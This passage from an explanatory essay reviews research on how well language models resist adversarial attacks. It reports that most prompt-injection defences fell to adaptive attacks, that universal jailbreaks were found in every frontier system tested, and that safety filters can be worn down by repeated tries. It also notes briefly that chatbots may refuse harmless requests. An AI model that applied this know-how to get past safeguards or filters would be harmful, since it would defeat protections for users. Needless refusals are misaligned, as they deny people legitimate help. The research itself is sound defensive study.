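| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| A separate program that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
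| A separate program that screens text | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker should not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| A hidden check the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

No defence was as robust as its inventors had claimed. With a survival chance of 1 in 12, a forecaster would have expected one survivor among twelve. If the forecaster had applied Laplace's rule to one defence at a time, lowering the estimate after each failure, the chance of no survivors would have been

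$$\frac{33}{36}\times\frac{34}{37}\times\cdots\times\frac{44}{47} \approx 40\%$$

The result was therefore a little worse than expected but not surprising. When these twelve are added to all 35 image defences, two of the 47 survived, and the estimated chance that the next defence will survive drops to about 6%.

The researchers thought the failure of the three defences that relied on training was consistent with the image record. Adversarial training was the one method that had lasted for image classifiers, but image networks trained on attacks collected or generated beforehand had failed, and the language defences had mostly been trained that way.

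The test was deliberately hard on the defences. The attackers assumed plenty of computing power and did not consider the effort each break took. They chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, so the sample is not random. But they checked every successful attack by hand, which removes the false positives that inflate many attack success rates.

### Size and thinking time

FAR.AI's 2023 essay had called for scaling laws for robustness, and the organisation later measured some. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked two families of language models, one ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They mostly tested the models on classification tasks, such as spam detection, so that errors would be unambiguous.

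Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, an automated attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, one model was more than 50 times as large as another but easier to fool. When the models compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

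Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it below 5% for models of every size.

Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' costs. Let $D$ be the computation that the defender spends on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their measurements roughly follow

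$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

with $s$ below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were one half, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. For any one model, then, the attacker gains when both sides double their spending. But $c$ was higher for larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued. This is a long extrapolation from classifiers much smaller than today's chatbots.

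Later measurements on chatbots also suggest modest gains from size. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked three versions of the chatbot Qwen2.5 and measured the computation needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the version with 0.5 billion parameters and the one with 7 billion, the computation needed rose 20-fold for an attack that uses the model's gradient and 2.8-fold for a less compute-intensive one that reuses stock prompts. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a larger model, since the 7-billion version has 14 times as many parameters. Within ten tries, the gradient attack still succeeded on 73% of requests against the larger version, down from 99% against the smaller one, and the stock-prompt attack succeeded on 94% against the larger version.

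Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier from Zeyu Wang's team has about a billion parameters and was trained on about 5 billion images. Its robust accuracy was 71%, about 9 points above the best result on RobustBench.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested a different kind of scale. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them work for longer. The researchers gave the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models tasks with one clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and let an attacker control part of the input. In most cases, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

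The result was much weaker on requests for harmful information. An automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this more to the scoring than to the model, because the attacker often found a harmless-looking version of the question that the rules allowed the model to answer. They also had 40 people try to break o1-preview, without telling them how long it was reasoning. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest of five reasoning settings to 22.6 at the highest, but barely changed across the three in between.

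Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust, but found that it made them less robust when attackers could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that on pictures altered to fool a chatbot, models given extra reasoning time were less accurate than models with adversarial training.

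The prediction of slow gains from size was roughly right. It did not cover reasoning time, which nobody could have studied on image classifiers that answer in a single step. More reasoning time does improve robustness, and it helps more the more clearly the developer can say what the model must not do.

### Average behaviour and the worst case

*AI in 2025* (2025), an editorial that accompanied a yearly review of AI safety research, describes the leading models of late 2025 as much more likely to refuse malicious requests than earlier ones. It calls the evidence on jailbreaks ambiguous and the situation "still dire", with plenty of attacks that work about 90% of the time on every model, and says robustness was not improving much. The writer labels all this as subjective impressions, but that year's tests gave similar results.

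Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, and the makers of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, released a version from each stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested these versions, and the table shows how often three automated attacks succeeded against each within ten tries.

| Stage of training | Gradient attack | Attack by a second chatbot | Stock prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any chat training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
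| After imitating good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After learning people's preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After practice on tasks with checkable answers | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model gained most of its resistance to adversarial attacks in the first stage of chat training and lost much of it in the next two. Developers add these later stages to make a model more useful, so here average performance improved while worst-case behaviour got worse.

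Extra safety training also had mixed results. It reduced the second chatbot's success rate against Qwen3 from 98% of requests to 75%, but raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. An automated judge scored all these tests, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the shifts are large.

Zaremba and colleagues mention a related finding by Ren and others that models with more computation in their main training tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks. The prediction from the image record has therefore held up fairly well, except that more reasoning time improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness.

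### Filters and monitoring

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023 and works with their developers on safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request.

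AISI also found that jailbreaks took more work to find for certain models and topics. For requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse, its experts needed 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies across companies.

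The editorial *AI in 2025* credits such practical gains to external safeguards, which are extra models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It quotes OpenAI as saying that a program that checks for unsafe content used up to 16% of the company's total computation in some recent launches, and that this share fell as the company learned more about the risks.

This attribution is plausible, but outsiders can't easily confirm it. Developers do not disclose their full set of protections, and a tester whose attack fails usually doesn't know whether the chatbot or a filter stopped it. Better training of the chatbot may account for part of the 40-fold rise. The comparison also covers two models and one topic, and it provides little evidence about models released since.

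All four filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed against most of the adapted attacks, but the researchers still called filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The attackers in that study could see each filter's score and retry without limit, whereas someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually can't see the score and may lose their account. Filters can therefore make an attack harder even if it eventually succeeds.

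FAR.AI's researchers had suggested something close to this in 2023. They thought the field of making models robust was crowded and progress was modest, so they preferred "fault tolerant" methods that still work when some AI systems have been fooled. They compared this to limiting what a computer program is allowed to do, so that a flaw in it causes less damage. They were writing about AI systems that supervise other AI systems, but the reasoning applies equally to a chatbot that will sometimes fail.

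### Where the image record misled

A forecast based on the image record would have been most wrong about the effort needed to find attacks. Robust accuracy measures whether an attack exists within the perturbation budget, not how long it took to find. For images that hardly matters, because a program can repeat a known attack on a new picture with almost no extra effort. A forecaster who knew only CIFAR-10 scores would have had no reason to predict that the time experts needed would rise 40-fold within six months, or even to ask about it.

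Such a rise helps a lot if it makes attackers give up or leaves time to catch them. It helps less once somebody publishes a jailbreak, after which protection depends on how quickly the developer blocks it. The rise may also be uneven. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between types of harm.

The image record also suggested that robustness would worsen language models' ordinary performance, as it still does in nearly all robust image classifiers. In language models, the loss has often been small. Redwood's classifier did as well as before on ordinary stories, and in the experiments by Howe and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. Longer reasoning takes more computation but improves ordinary answers. In chatbots, the loss is more likely to appear as refusals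 of harmless requests, which the accuracy figures in these studies don't measure.

Finally, experience with images led many researchers to test language defences only with automated attacks and to take it as a good sign when those attacks failed. In October 2025 people were still stronger attackers than programs. More than 500 people took part in a contest run for *The Attacker Moves Second*. On a selected set of defences and tasks, they succeeded every time as a group, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Forecasters who expected language defences to fail were right, but anyone who relied on automated attacks to judge them would have been too optimistic about many of them.
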